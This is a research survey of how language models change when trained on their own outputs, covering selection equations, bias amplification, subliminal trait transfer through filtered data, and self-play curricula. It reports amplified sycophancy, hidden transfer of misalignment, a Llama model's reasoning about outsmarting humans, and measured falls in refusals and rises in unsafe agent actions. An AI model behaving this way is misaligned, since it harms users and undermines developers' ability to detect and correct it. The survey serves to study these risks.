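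If the variance is zero, so is the shift. When a model flatters users in every draft, for example, even a perfect judge has no better draft to keep. If 1% of drafts give the intended answer, the two-to-one judge adds only about one percentage point in the first round and needs seven rounds to bring intended answers above half. A loop with so little variance needs outside input, such as examples written by people or by another model.

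Animal and plant breeders use a version of the same idea to predict the next generation. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits*, a study of dairy sheep, writes it as ΔG = i × r × σ. For a learning loop this becomes

shift = selection intensity × agreement × spread

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the trait, which ranges from −1 to 1. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen group is above the average candidate. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* defines it this way for crops.

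The loop in *Value Dynamics* keeps the best two of six answers. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the best of six lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, so the intensity is the average of the two, about 0.95. Suppose caution in answers about money has a spread of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the judge's ranking correlates with it at 0.5. One round should raise caution by 0.95 × 0.5 × 10, or nearly 5 points. If the correlation is −0.5, caution should fall by the same amount.

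Stricter selection has diminishing returns. Keeping the best two of 12 answers instead of the best two of six doubles the work of writing and grading them but raises the intensity only from 0.95 to 1.37, whereas doubling the agreement would double the shift. If the agreement is negative, stricter selection makes the model worse faster. Agreement here means agreement with the intended values, not the agreement between successive judges that CREAM measures.

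### Traits that travel with quality

A trait can spread even if the judge ignores it. Suppose half of a model's answers carry a bias, such as a habit of recommending one brand, and these answers also happen to be clearer. The judge cares only about clarity. When it compares a biased answer with an unbiased one, the biased answer wins 80% of the time. If the loop draws two answers at random and keeps the winner, the new share of biased answers is

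p′ = p² + 2 × 0.8 × p(1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 65%, then 79%, then 89%, even if the judge never makes a mistake about clarity. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) confirmed experimentally that preference training can amplify a bias that correlates with quality, because the labels record which answer is better but not why.

Frank's version of the Price equation for several traits gives the general rule. With two traits, the change due to selection is

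change in bias = (variance of bias × pull on bias) + (covariance of bias and clarity × pull on clarity)

A pull is how strongly the judge favours one trait when the other is held constant. The change in bias is the pull on bias times the variance of bias, plus the pull on clarity times the covariance of the two traits. If the judge ignores bias, the first product is zero but the second remains. Bias can grow even when the judge marks it down. For example, if both traits are measured in standard deviations, their covariance is 0.5, and the pulls are 0.6 on clarity and −0.2 on bias, then bias changes by (1 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = +0.1.

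It can be hard to tell whether a judge rewards a trait itself or something else that tends to accompany it. When answers grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the judge may have rewarded length, or the longer answers may also have been more complete. Giving the judge pairs of equally good answers that differ in length could separate the two explanations, because length would no longer covary with quality.

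### What happens when nothing selects

Even without a judge, a loop can move a trait. Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from examples produced by the previous one, as languages pass from parents to children. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed it for Bayesian learners. Such a learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible explanation before it sees any data, and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, set out the steps:

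1. A learner sees data d from the previous learner.
2. It picks an explanation h at random, in proportion to its revised probability p(h | d).
3. It generates new data from h for the next learner.

If all the learners share the same prior, the chain converges to it, because steps 2 and 3 alternate between drawing an explanation given the data and drawing data given the explanation. Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling, and in the long run it draws each explanation at a rate equal to its prior probability.

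For example, suppose every learner's prior gives a 90% chance that assistants should be evasive and a 10% chance that they should be frank. A frank assistant's answer sounds frank 80% of the time, and an evasive assistant's answer does 20% of the time. The first teacher is completely frank, and each learner sees one answer. The chance that the learner turns out evasive is 75% in the first generation, 87% in the second and 90% in the third, where it stays. More examples per generation would slow the change but lead to the same result. In Price's equation, the covariance is zero throughout, so all the change comes from the second term.

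*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes two experiments with people. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had each person redraw the previous person's picture from memory, and in 20 steps an owl became a cat. In a later experiment, people reproduced a cloud of points scattered around a downward-sloping line, and after nine repetitions the line sloped upwards. The paper also proves that the original lesson can survive if each learner gets slightly more examples than the one before. The number of examples has to grow only with the logarithm of the generation number, which is very slow. The proof assumes Bayesian learners and a finite set of possible explanations.

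Zhu and Griffiths applied the procedure to GPT-4 without changing its weights. They gave the model the results of ten coin flips, asked it to estimate how often the coin would land heads, and used the estimate to generate the next ten flips. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds, starting with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and most estimates drifted towards 0 or 1. They interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior, and it resembles the prior that similar experiments found in people. But a learner that repeated the observed share of heads would drift to the same extremes, as the loop with no preference does, so the coin test alone can't show whether the drift comes from a prior. It does show that a model can drift when only the text it reads changes, which matters for agents that learn through notes.

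When models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered text, rare forms vanish and the output becomes less varied. This is called model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) treats it as iterated learning and uses theories of how languages evolve to predict what will disappear first. The researchers ran ten generations with two models of seven billion weights each. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Starting from the same model each time mimics learners who share a prior.

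In one model, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had lost 68% of its original diversity by the tenth generation, while the most common quarter had lost 12%. Irregular English verb forms had fallen by 43%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns.

Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently similar meanings took similar forms. In the LLaMA-2 model, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31. Discarding 30% of the passages at random made no significant difference, but discarding the 30% that a larger model scored lowest, on tests of whether a reader could recover the content, left the score at 0.48. This is consistent with the breeder's equation, because random selection has an agreement of zero.

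They call the link to Bayesian learning a structural correspondence because no one knows when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian updating. They also measured language, not conduct. If values follow the same pattern, the most vulnerable would be those a model rarely has to act on, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request. A loop that restarts from the base model each time might also lose any values fine-tuning had added, because the base model's habits act as the prior.

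### Rewarding the most likely answer

Some self-rewarding methods skip the written marking scheme and use the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the effect sharpening. Training looks for the new model π′ that earns the highest average reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model π. The best solution is

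π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, and ∝ means "proportional to". If the reward is the logarithm of the answer's own probability, r = log π(y | x), then exp(r/β) is π^(1/β), and the result is

π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Training therefore raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the power is 2. If a model has only two possible answers and gives the intended one 60% of the time, that answer's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, after one round of training, then to 84% and 96% after the next two. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and 4%.

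With more than two answers, sharpening and majority voting can disagree. Suppose a model gives the intended response 60% of the time, split evenly across six wordings at 10% each, and uses the same flattering phrase the other 40% of the time. A vote that grouped answers by meaning would favour the intended response. Sharpening compares exact wordings, so the intended share falls from 60% to 27% in one round and 2% in the next. Sharpening therefore gives a flawed habit that always takes the same form an advantage over good conduct that varies with the situation.

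Huang and colleagues argue that sharpening can help because a language model writes one piece at a time and may miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. They found that choosing the most probable of 50 complete answers often beat the usual method of always taking the most likely next piece, across several models and reasoning tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's correct solutions were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones. Sharpening depends on this link between probability and quality, which is plausible for mathematics but not guaranteed for values, because a model that often flatters people will assign flattery a high probability.

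*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to many rounds and proves a guarantee. The proof assumes that the family of models under training includes the ideal solution to each round and that β is small compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round. It also assumes that the model's favourite answer to any prompt has a probability of at least c in every round and leads the runner-up by a margin γ. Apart from constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then at most

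(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ measures how unsure the original model was of its most likely answers. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with T, so even a model that starts out very unsure becomes confident after enough rounds.

The theorem is about how confident the model becomes in its own favourite answer, regardless of whether that answer is good. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but it also describes the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which the theorem doesn't establish. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so with exact updates the favourite answer stays the same while the effect of the model's initial uncertainty fades. If the original model preferred flattery, the theorem implies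 that it will become reliably flattering. The theorem also assumes a minimum confidence in every round, which is some of the stability it is meant to explain.

### Where real training departs from the equations

The equations assume that the new model reproduces the kept answers exactly. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only part of the way towards them, and it also changes answers to prompts that were not in the training set. DPO also trains the model against the worse answers, so the model can produce answers beyond the range of the original candidates. A real model may therefore exceed the limit that Ferbach and colleagues derived, which is the best answers present at the start. A language model also rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a lack of spread means that good answers are too rare to appear among the candidates.

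A model's average behavior can also be a misleading guide to whether majority voting will correct it. Suppose a model points out mistakes 90% of the time when the user seems calm and 30% of the time when the user seems upset, with equal numbers of each. Its 60% average suggests that voting will correct it. But if training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect the other, repeated voting moves the rate to 100% for calm users and zero for upset users, and the average ends at 50%. The average falls slowly at first, to just over 59% after one round and 56% after two, while the model points out upset users' mistakes less and less often. In real training, changes usually do carry over between similar prompts, which might raise the rate for upset users or lower it for calm ones.

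The end points also describe what happens after many rounds, but most experiments run only a few. Under the majority rule, a model that starts at 52% reaches only 60% after four rounds, although it would eventually reach 100%. Researchers who stopped there and ignored changes of less than 15 percentage points would report that the trait had stayed the same.

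## Does training on its own outputs strengthen a model's existing traits?

Training on its own outputs usually doesn't strengthen a model's existing traits. When a model trains on its own unselected answers, a trait tends to persist or fade. It grows reliably when something favours it round after round. Early experiments suggested a more pessimistic answer.

### An early warning from GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, started with GPT-2, a small early language model, and 1,518 US news articles split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained the model on these articles and had it write a synthetic version of each one. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new generation on the articles the previous one had written. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of everything the models wrote.

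Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Training on the balanced human articles raised the share to 53.7%, and training on synthetic articles took it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation.

GPT-2 always wrote its most likely continuation. This may have worked as a hidden form of selection, because it turns a slight lean in the probabilities into a fixed choice in the text. The text was also largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so a label such as "right-leaning" means less there than it does for a real article.

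Mixing 10% of the human articles into every round left the right-leaning share at 41.9% in the tenth generation. But when the researchers began with centrist articles only, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% with the same remedy. The human articles in that mix were centrist too, and outside data can't correct a lean that they share.

### Copying without a judge

Roe and colleagues ran a much broader test on newer models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They planted one of seven traits in each model: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and "misalignment" (giving reckless financial advice).

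The experiments used three kinds of training. In the first, the model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and the next model was fine-tuned on the answers. In the second, the model wrote free-form documents, to imitate how generated text on the internet ends up in later models' pre-training. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO). In the first two, nearly every cycle began with a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the generated text.

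When models trained on their own documents, traits grew by the required 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also rare when they trained on their own answers. One model's superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and then trained each generation on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 planting examples, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger training sets made the outcome steadier but didn't strengthen the trait. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles.

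Drift probably explains part of this pattern, because a trait's share in a random sample of 30 answers can be off by about nine percentage points, compared with less than two in a sample of 1,000. A fresh model also learns less from a small sample, which would explain why so many traits faded. For example, if a planted trait starts 50 points above the original model's level and each fresh copy picks up 80% of the previous model's gap, the gap shrinks to 40 points, then 32, then about 26.

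The researchers also tried to repeat the cases in which training on answers had strengthened a trait. When they kept the model with the planted trait and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also planted the trait afresh, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure may be so low partly because many of the replanted models lacked a trait to amplify. Planting was unreliable. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the trait from barely present to moderate, and two more made it very strong.

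When a trait did grow, the model usually became less coherent. The superstitious model reached roughly the maximum score by writing strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, since nobody would keep using such a model. More worryingly, the most sycophantic models fell into repetitive praise but stayed superficially fluent while endorsing plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only for broken text could miss these endorsements.

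### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from examples that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their method. They first give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those answers and ask it about animals.

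*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original results from Cloud's team, who used copies of the same model as teacher and student. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the team had removed any answer that referred to the trait. The team also trained teachers to be broadly misaligned, and these passed on their misalignment through numbers even after the team had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

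That shared origin probably matters. The change in weights that made the teacher prefer owls also slightly changed which numbers it tends to write. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to write those numbers may change in a similar direction, and so come to prefer owls too. Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that Cloud's version of this explanation covers a single small step of training and requires the two models to share their starting weights. A model that trains on its own outputs meets that requirement automatically.

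Gisler's team tested whether ordinary prose could carry a trait too. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase sentences about other subjects. They discarded paraphrases that contained words linked to the animal or that a model scored below a strict threshold for faithfulness. A second model rechecked a sample of the rest and rejected about 2%. Students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases from a teacher told to love dolphins named dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher with no instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two or three points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

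The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, and the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Someone reading the training data would have found faithful paraphrases of the insults and no sign of the preference the students picked up.

Analyzing a whole dataset can reveal more than reading its examples one at a time. Jürß and Liò studied datasets of short answers that pass biases between models, even models from different families. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answers, and looked for the words closest to the average difference. When the unbiased model was a copy of the one that wrote the answers, a word related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 closest 97% of the time, with false alarms in 7% of checks. When they had to use other models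 for comparison, the detection rate fell to 57% and false alarms rose to 11%. The method identifies the topic of a bias but not whether the bias is for or against it. It would also be hard to apply to a trait that the original model already had, because no unbiased copy would exist.

The effect may reach beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 student models that trained only on numbers also came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's favoured animal, colour or style. The researchers compared teachers with different attitudes for two traits, and found a similar shift even when the teacher hated the thing.

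However, subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setting, about 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when it had the same instructions as in training, and about 13% did when it had none, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

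Other results suggest the effect is real. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the paraphrase experiment with a Llama model and a preference for tigers, and traces the transfer to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Cloud's team also found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

When a model trains on its own outputs, deleting bad examples may not remove the trait that produced them. If a developer removes every flattering answer from a model's output and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, the copy might still pick up some of the tendency to flatter. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it, which would catch traits that a reader of the text cannot see.

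### When the newest answer always wins

In Roe's DPO loop, traits grew across a wide range of settings when each cycle started with the weights from the previous one. The loop always treats the latest model's answer as the preferred one over the original model's. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and reckless financial advice hardly rose at all.

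After the first round of training, the models scored close to the original model on the planted trait, and their scores rose in later rounds. DPO can amplify a difference between old and new answers that is too small for the trait test to detect. A score near the original's after the first round is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will be safe.

Coherence also held up better than in the other experiments, although sentences became much shorter. In the superstitious runs that stayed coherent, the range of plausible next words grew as the trait strengthened, so these models had not collapsed into a few stock phrases. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying of their settings, because a model can become more biased while still seeming to work.

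However, the experiment's design fixed the direction of change, because the newer answer was always labeled as the better one, regardless of its content. Real users could apply the same steady pressure. People often like agreeable answers, and a company might retrain its model on their ratings. But the experiment did not test whether users, or the model itself, would keep choosing increasingly superstitious answers. If they began to prefer less superstitious answers, some of the labels would flip and the pressure would weaken or reverse.

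### Restarting from the original model

Roe and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment but trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest pairs in each cycle, and the growth mostly vanished. The only exception was when the learning rate never fell and every cycle used a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

Suppose the original model scores 20 for superstition and one cycle of DPO can raise a model's score by about 10 points. Over three cycles, the scores are 30, 40 and 50 if each cycle continues from the previous cycle's weights, but 30 every time if each cycle restarts from the original model. The preference pairs favor superstition in both cases, but the increases add up only when the weights carry over. DPO's penalty for moving too far from a reference model doesn't prevent this, because the reference is the model that began the cycle,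 which is more superstitious each time.

Carrying weights forward was not enough to amplify a trait. Roe's team found no amplification when they kept training a single model on its own documents without restarting. For hopelessness, training on answers gave much the same erratic pattern with and without restarts. Nothing in either loop consistently favoured the trait, so there was no consistent effect to accumulate across rounds.

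Evidence from another group suggests that restarting slows this strengthening more in some cases than in others. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on human-written professional biographies, and then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself. To measure gender bias, they asked it to pick the right occupation from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician, and scored the difference in its accuracy between men's and women's biographies, with a higher score meaning more bias. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it saw three real biographies and wrote a new one.

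| Training on own outputs | Weights carry over | Each round restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, answers | Erratic growth in hopelessness | Rare, erratic growth; traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | No growth | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Growth in many settings | Almost no growth |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continued biographies | Bias score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 | Rose from 13.2 to 17.9 |
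| Proskurina and colleagues, new biographies from examples | 13.2 at the start, 13.5 at the end | Rose from 13.2 to 18.9 |

In the first biography experiment, restarting reduced the growth only slightly. But most of the rise with restarts came in the first round, when the score reached 17.5. After that, the score fluctuated without a clear trend, falling to 14.2 at one point. This looks more like a one-time increase that each later round roughly reproduced than like bias that kept compounding.

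In the second biography experiment, the low final bias score of the model without restarts is misleading and makes restarts look harmful. The score had risen to 18.8 by the second round, then fell as the model lost its general abilities. By the fifth round, the model scored 24.6% on a four-option knowledge test, about what guessing would give. A model that can no longer recognise a nurse or a physician is less able to treat men and women differently. The model with restarts kept more of its ability and more of its bias.

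Restarting also has a drawback that these experiments don't measure, because it prevents good changes from accumulating as well as bad ones. If a sound judge moved a model 10 points towards the intended values in each round, carrying the weights forward would let those gains add up, while restarting would lose most of them unless the new training examples could reproduce them. Restarting is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the judge is moving the model towards the intended values or away from them.

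### Adding a judge that takes sides

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project that kept two of every six answers for training, tested what happens when the judge choosing them favors a particular kind of answer. The researcher had trained some small models, with four and seven billion weights, to prefer risky gambles and others to write insecure code, and varied who judged the answers and where the candidate answers came from. For insecure code, the test covered only how the models described their own coding habits.

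The simplest prediction was that the model's level of the trait after each round would equal the average for the answers the judge had kept. On a scale from 0 to 1, this prediction was off by an average of 0.081 over 340 rounds, while predicting no change was off by 0.128.

The researcher then forecast whole runs from the first round alone, assuming that the two quantities in the breeder's equation, the spread of the candidates and the judge's agreement with the trait, would stay the same. The forecast's average error for the final trait score was 0.118. A forecast of no change missed by 0.431, so the average run ended about 43 points on a 100-point scale from where it began. The average run had already moved about 31 points after one round.

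Two interventions, each tried in a single experiment, suggest that spread and agreement were causes and not just predictors. In one run, with the unmodified base model as judge, the trait had climbed almost to the top of the scale. It came back down after the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. In another run, the trait was stuck because the candidates had become too alike. Adding answers from the base model restored some variety, and the judge's preference began to move the trait again.

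The first case also shows that a judge can fail to correct a model's planted trait even if the judge was never trained to have it. The base model had not gone through the training that made the other model risk-seeking, yet its choices did not make that model less risk-seeking.

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in the judge's agreement with the trait during a run. This agreement can change even if the judge doesn't, because the answers it sees change. For example, a judge might prefer detailed answers. Early on, those might also be the cautious ones, but a few rounds later the model may have learned to recommend gambles in detail, and the same judge would then favour risk. In one group of runs that differed only in their random choices, this drift pushed some scores up and others down. When simulations included random variation, 89% of the final scores fell inside ranges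 meant to hold 80%, so the ranges were slightly too wide. They are a fair guide to where runs might end, but they can't be used to predict the direction of a particular run.

The large shifts here are compatible with the small ones in most of Roe's experiments. Roe's models there copied unselected answers, so nothing consistently favoured a trait, and the breeder's equation predicts no steady change without selection. DPO with a fixed winner pushed consistently in one direction, and carrying the weights forward let the changes add up. In *Value Dynamics*, the judge determined whether a trait strengthened or weakened. Training a model on its own outputs therefore preserves its traits more than it strengthens them, and selection changes them. The two kinds of experiment also differ in other ways, including the traits and the amount of training, and no one has run all seven of Roe's traits through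 a loop with a judge.

### A verbal habit that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real example. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and mentions of gremlins by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and became more common in later models.

The investigators found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During reinforcement learning, the reward for this personality was meant to encourage playful language. Playful language tended to include goblins, so the reward unintentionally favoured them too. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

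The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins became more common during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without those instructions. OpenAI then found many examples mentioning the creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company describes a loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, some of the model's answers become training data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit further.

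OpenAI did not measure how much of the growth came from reusing the answers and how much from the reward itself. The case still shows that starting a new model from clean weights may not remove an old habit, because the training data can bring it back. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of goblins. The habit is still in the weights, and OpenAI has published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

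## What happens when a model sets its own tasks?

In most of the loops described so far, people or a separate model supplied the prompts, and selection began only once there were answers to compare. Some models now also write their own tasks. This adds an earlier stage of selection, because a judge can reward or punish only the behaviour that the tasks bring out.

### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to invent and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and its output. To solve one, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would give a stated output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. People supplied only one trivial program, which returns its input.

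Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads some of its earlier puzzles and writes new ones, with an instruction to make them different.
2. A code runner executes each program. It discards any that crash, load certain risky packages or give a different result on a second run.
3. The model attempts the puzzles, and the code runner checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both roles.

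As solver, the model earns 1 for a right answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on s, the share of several trial attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

| Attempts that succeed | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The idea is that the model learns little from a puzzle it always solves or never solves. The reward formula favours the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves four times earns 0.5.

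The method worked well for improving skills. The average score of a coding model with seven billion parameters rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, which its puzzles did not directly cover. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

Most of this gain came from practising on self-written puzzles with a reliable checker, and much less from learning which puzzles to write. When Zhao's team let an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model write puzzles but trained it only to solve them, its average score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. The full method, which also rewarded the model for the puzzles it proposed, reached 46.8%.

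### Practice built from earlier attempts

Much of what people do on a computer can't be checked by running code. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model as the judge instead. The system learns unfamiliar software with three components: an agent that clicks and types, a judge that monitors the screen, and a task writer.

The task writer starts with basic exercises. The agent attempts them, and the judge labels each step as useful or as leading to failure or a pointless loop. Training makes the useful steps more likely and the others less likely. The task writer then reads the judge's reports, updates a guidebook to the software, and writes harder exercises suited to what the agent can now do. Across five programs, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

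The system as a whole sets its own curriculum, but "self-set" is a loose description here because the agent whose weights change neither writes nor grades the tasks. AgentGen, another such system, uses a model to generate simulated environments and then planning tasks within them, and trains an agent on attempts at those tasks.

Later designs differ in how the work is checked. R-Zero uses separate copies of one model to write and solve questions, and rewards the question-writer when the solver's answers disagree with one another. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's progress levels off after a few rounds. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) describes G-Zero, which has no external checker and learns from how hints change a model's responses. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the question-writer and solver, while *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks with rewards that can be checked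 in parts. SPICE takes its questions from document collections, and *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves it dependent on human-written text.

A model that sets its own tasks may benefit from outside examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. With no examples to start from, GPT-5.5 produced an estimated 11.1 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 produced 12.0, and different models favoured quite different kinds. The estimate rose to 29.1 when the team drew examples from a whole pool of existing instructions. A model left to itself therefore practises a narrow range of tasks, and its training largely determines which tasks those are.

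Yu and colleagues also found that most self-play research concentrates on subjects with checkable answers. In other subjects, a model has to judge the answers, and surface features can mislead it. On 150 comparisons designed to test whether judges are swayed by length, formatting or a confident tone, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better answer 36% of the time. Giving it a written marking scheme raised that to 75%. A curriculum meant to exercise honesty or tact would have to rely on such judges.

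### What a reward for difficulty leaves out

A reward for solving puzzles, like Zhang and Li's hidden mathematics test, doesn't detect weaker refusals. In Price's equation, the selection term for refusal may be zero, but the other term, which covers side effects of training, can still be negative.

Adding harmful requests to the pool of possible tasks would only partly help to maintain refusals, even with a checker that could recognise a proper refusal. The proposer is rewarded for tasks that teach the model something new. If the model refuses a request every time, its success rate is 100% and the proposer earns nothing for setting it. If refusals slip to 90%, the proposer earns 0.1, while a hard puzzle can still earn 0.75. The model would therefore practise refusing only after it had started to fail, and even then the reward would mostly favour puzzles.

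Training could also directly discourage any refusals that occur during practice, because a solver that declines a puzzle earns no reward. Programming puzzles give a model few reasons to refuse, so this effect may be tiny, but it would be larger for an agent practising on email or web browsing.

Zhao's team did notice one worrying passage. A Llama model trained with their method wrote, while reasoning about a puzzle, that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single passage is weak evidence of how the model would act. Zhao and colleagues treated it as a reason for oversight and further safety work, but did not measure whether such passages became more common.

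### What happened to refusals

Shao and colleagues did measure safety. They compared four published models trained with Absolute Zero with the models they were trained from. For HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge rated safe. For RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code), it shows the percentage that the model clearly refused.

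| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest base model's drop on HarmBench, 18 answers out of 400, could be chance on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for all 14 drops. The drop was clearest on malicious-code requests, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one.

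Shao's team also repeated the training of the two smaller models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so the losses seem to accumulate with training.

Two features of the experiment make the results harder to interpret. The starting models had not been through the full post-training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so the experiment shows the loss of a rather weak tendency to refuse. Greater skill can also look like lower safety. HEx-PHI, for example, counts an answer as unsafe only if it fully carries out the harmful request, so a model that went from half-useful answers to complete ones would score worse even if it was no more willing to help. The malicious-code test is less open to this objection because it counts refusals directly.

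The agents in the study began with more post-training, but they also became less safe. AgentGen, built on a Llama model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, became less safe on a test of 2,000 agent tasks. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent on 140 risky computer tasks, and the rate at which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in one category, involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block bots), though each category contained only a handful of tasks.

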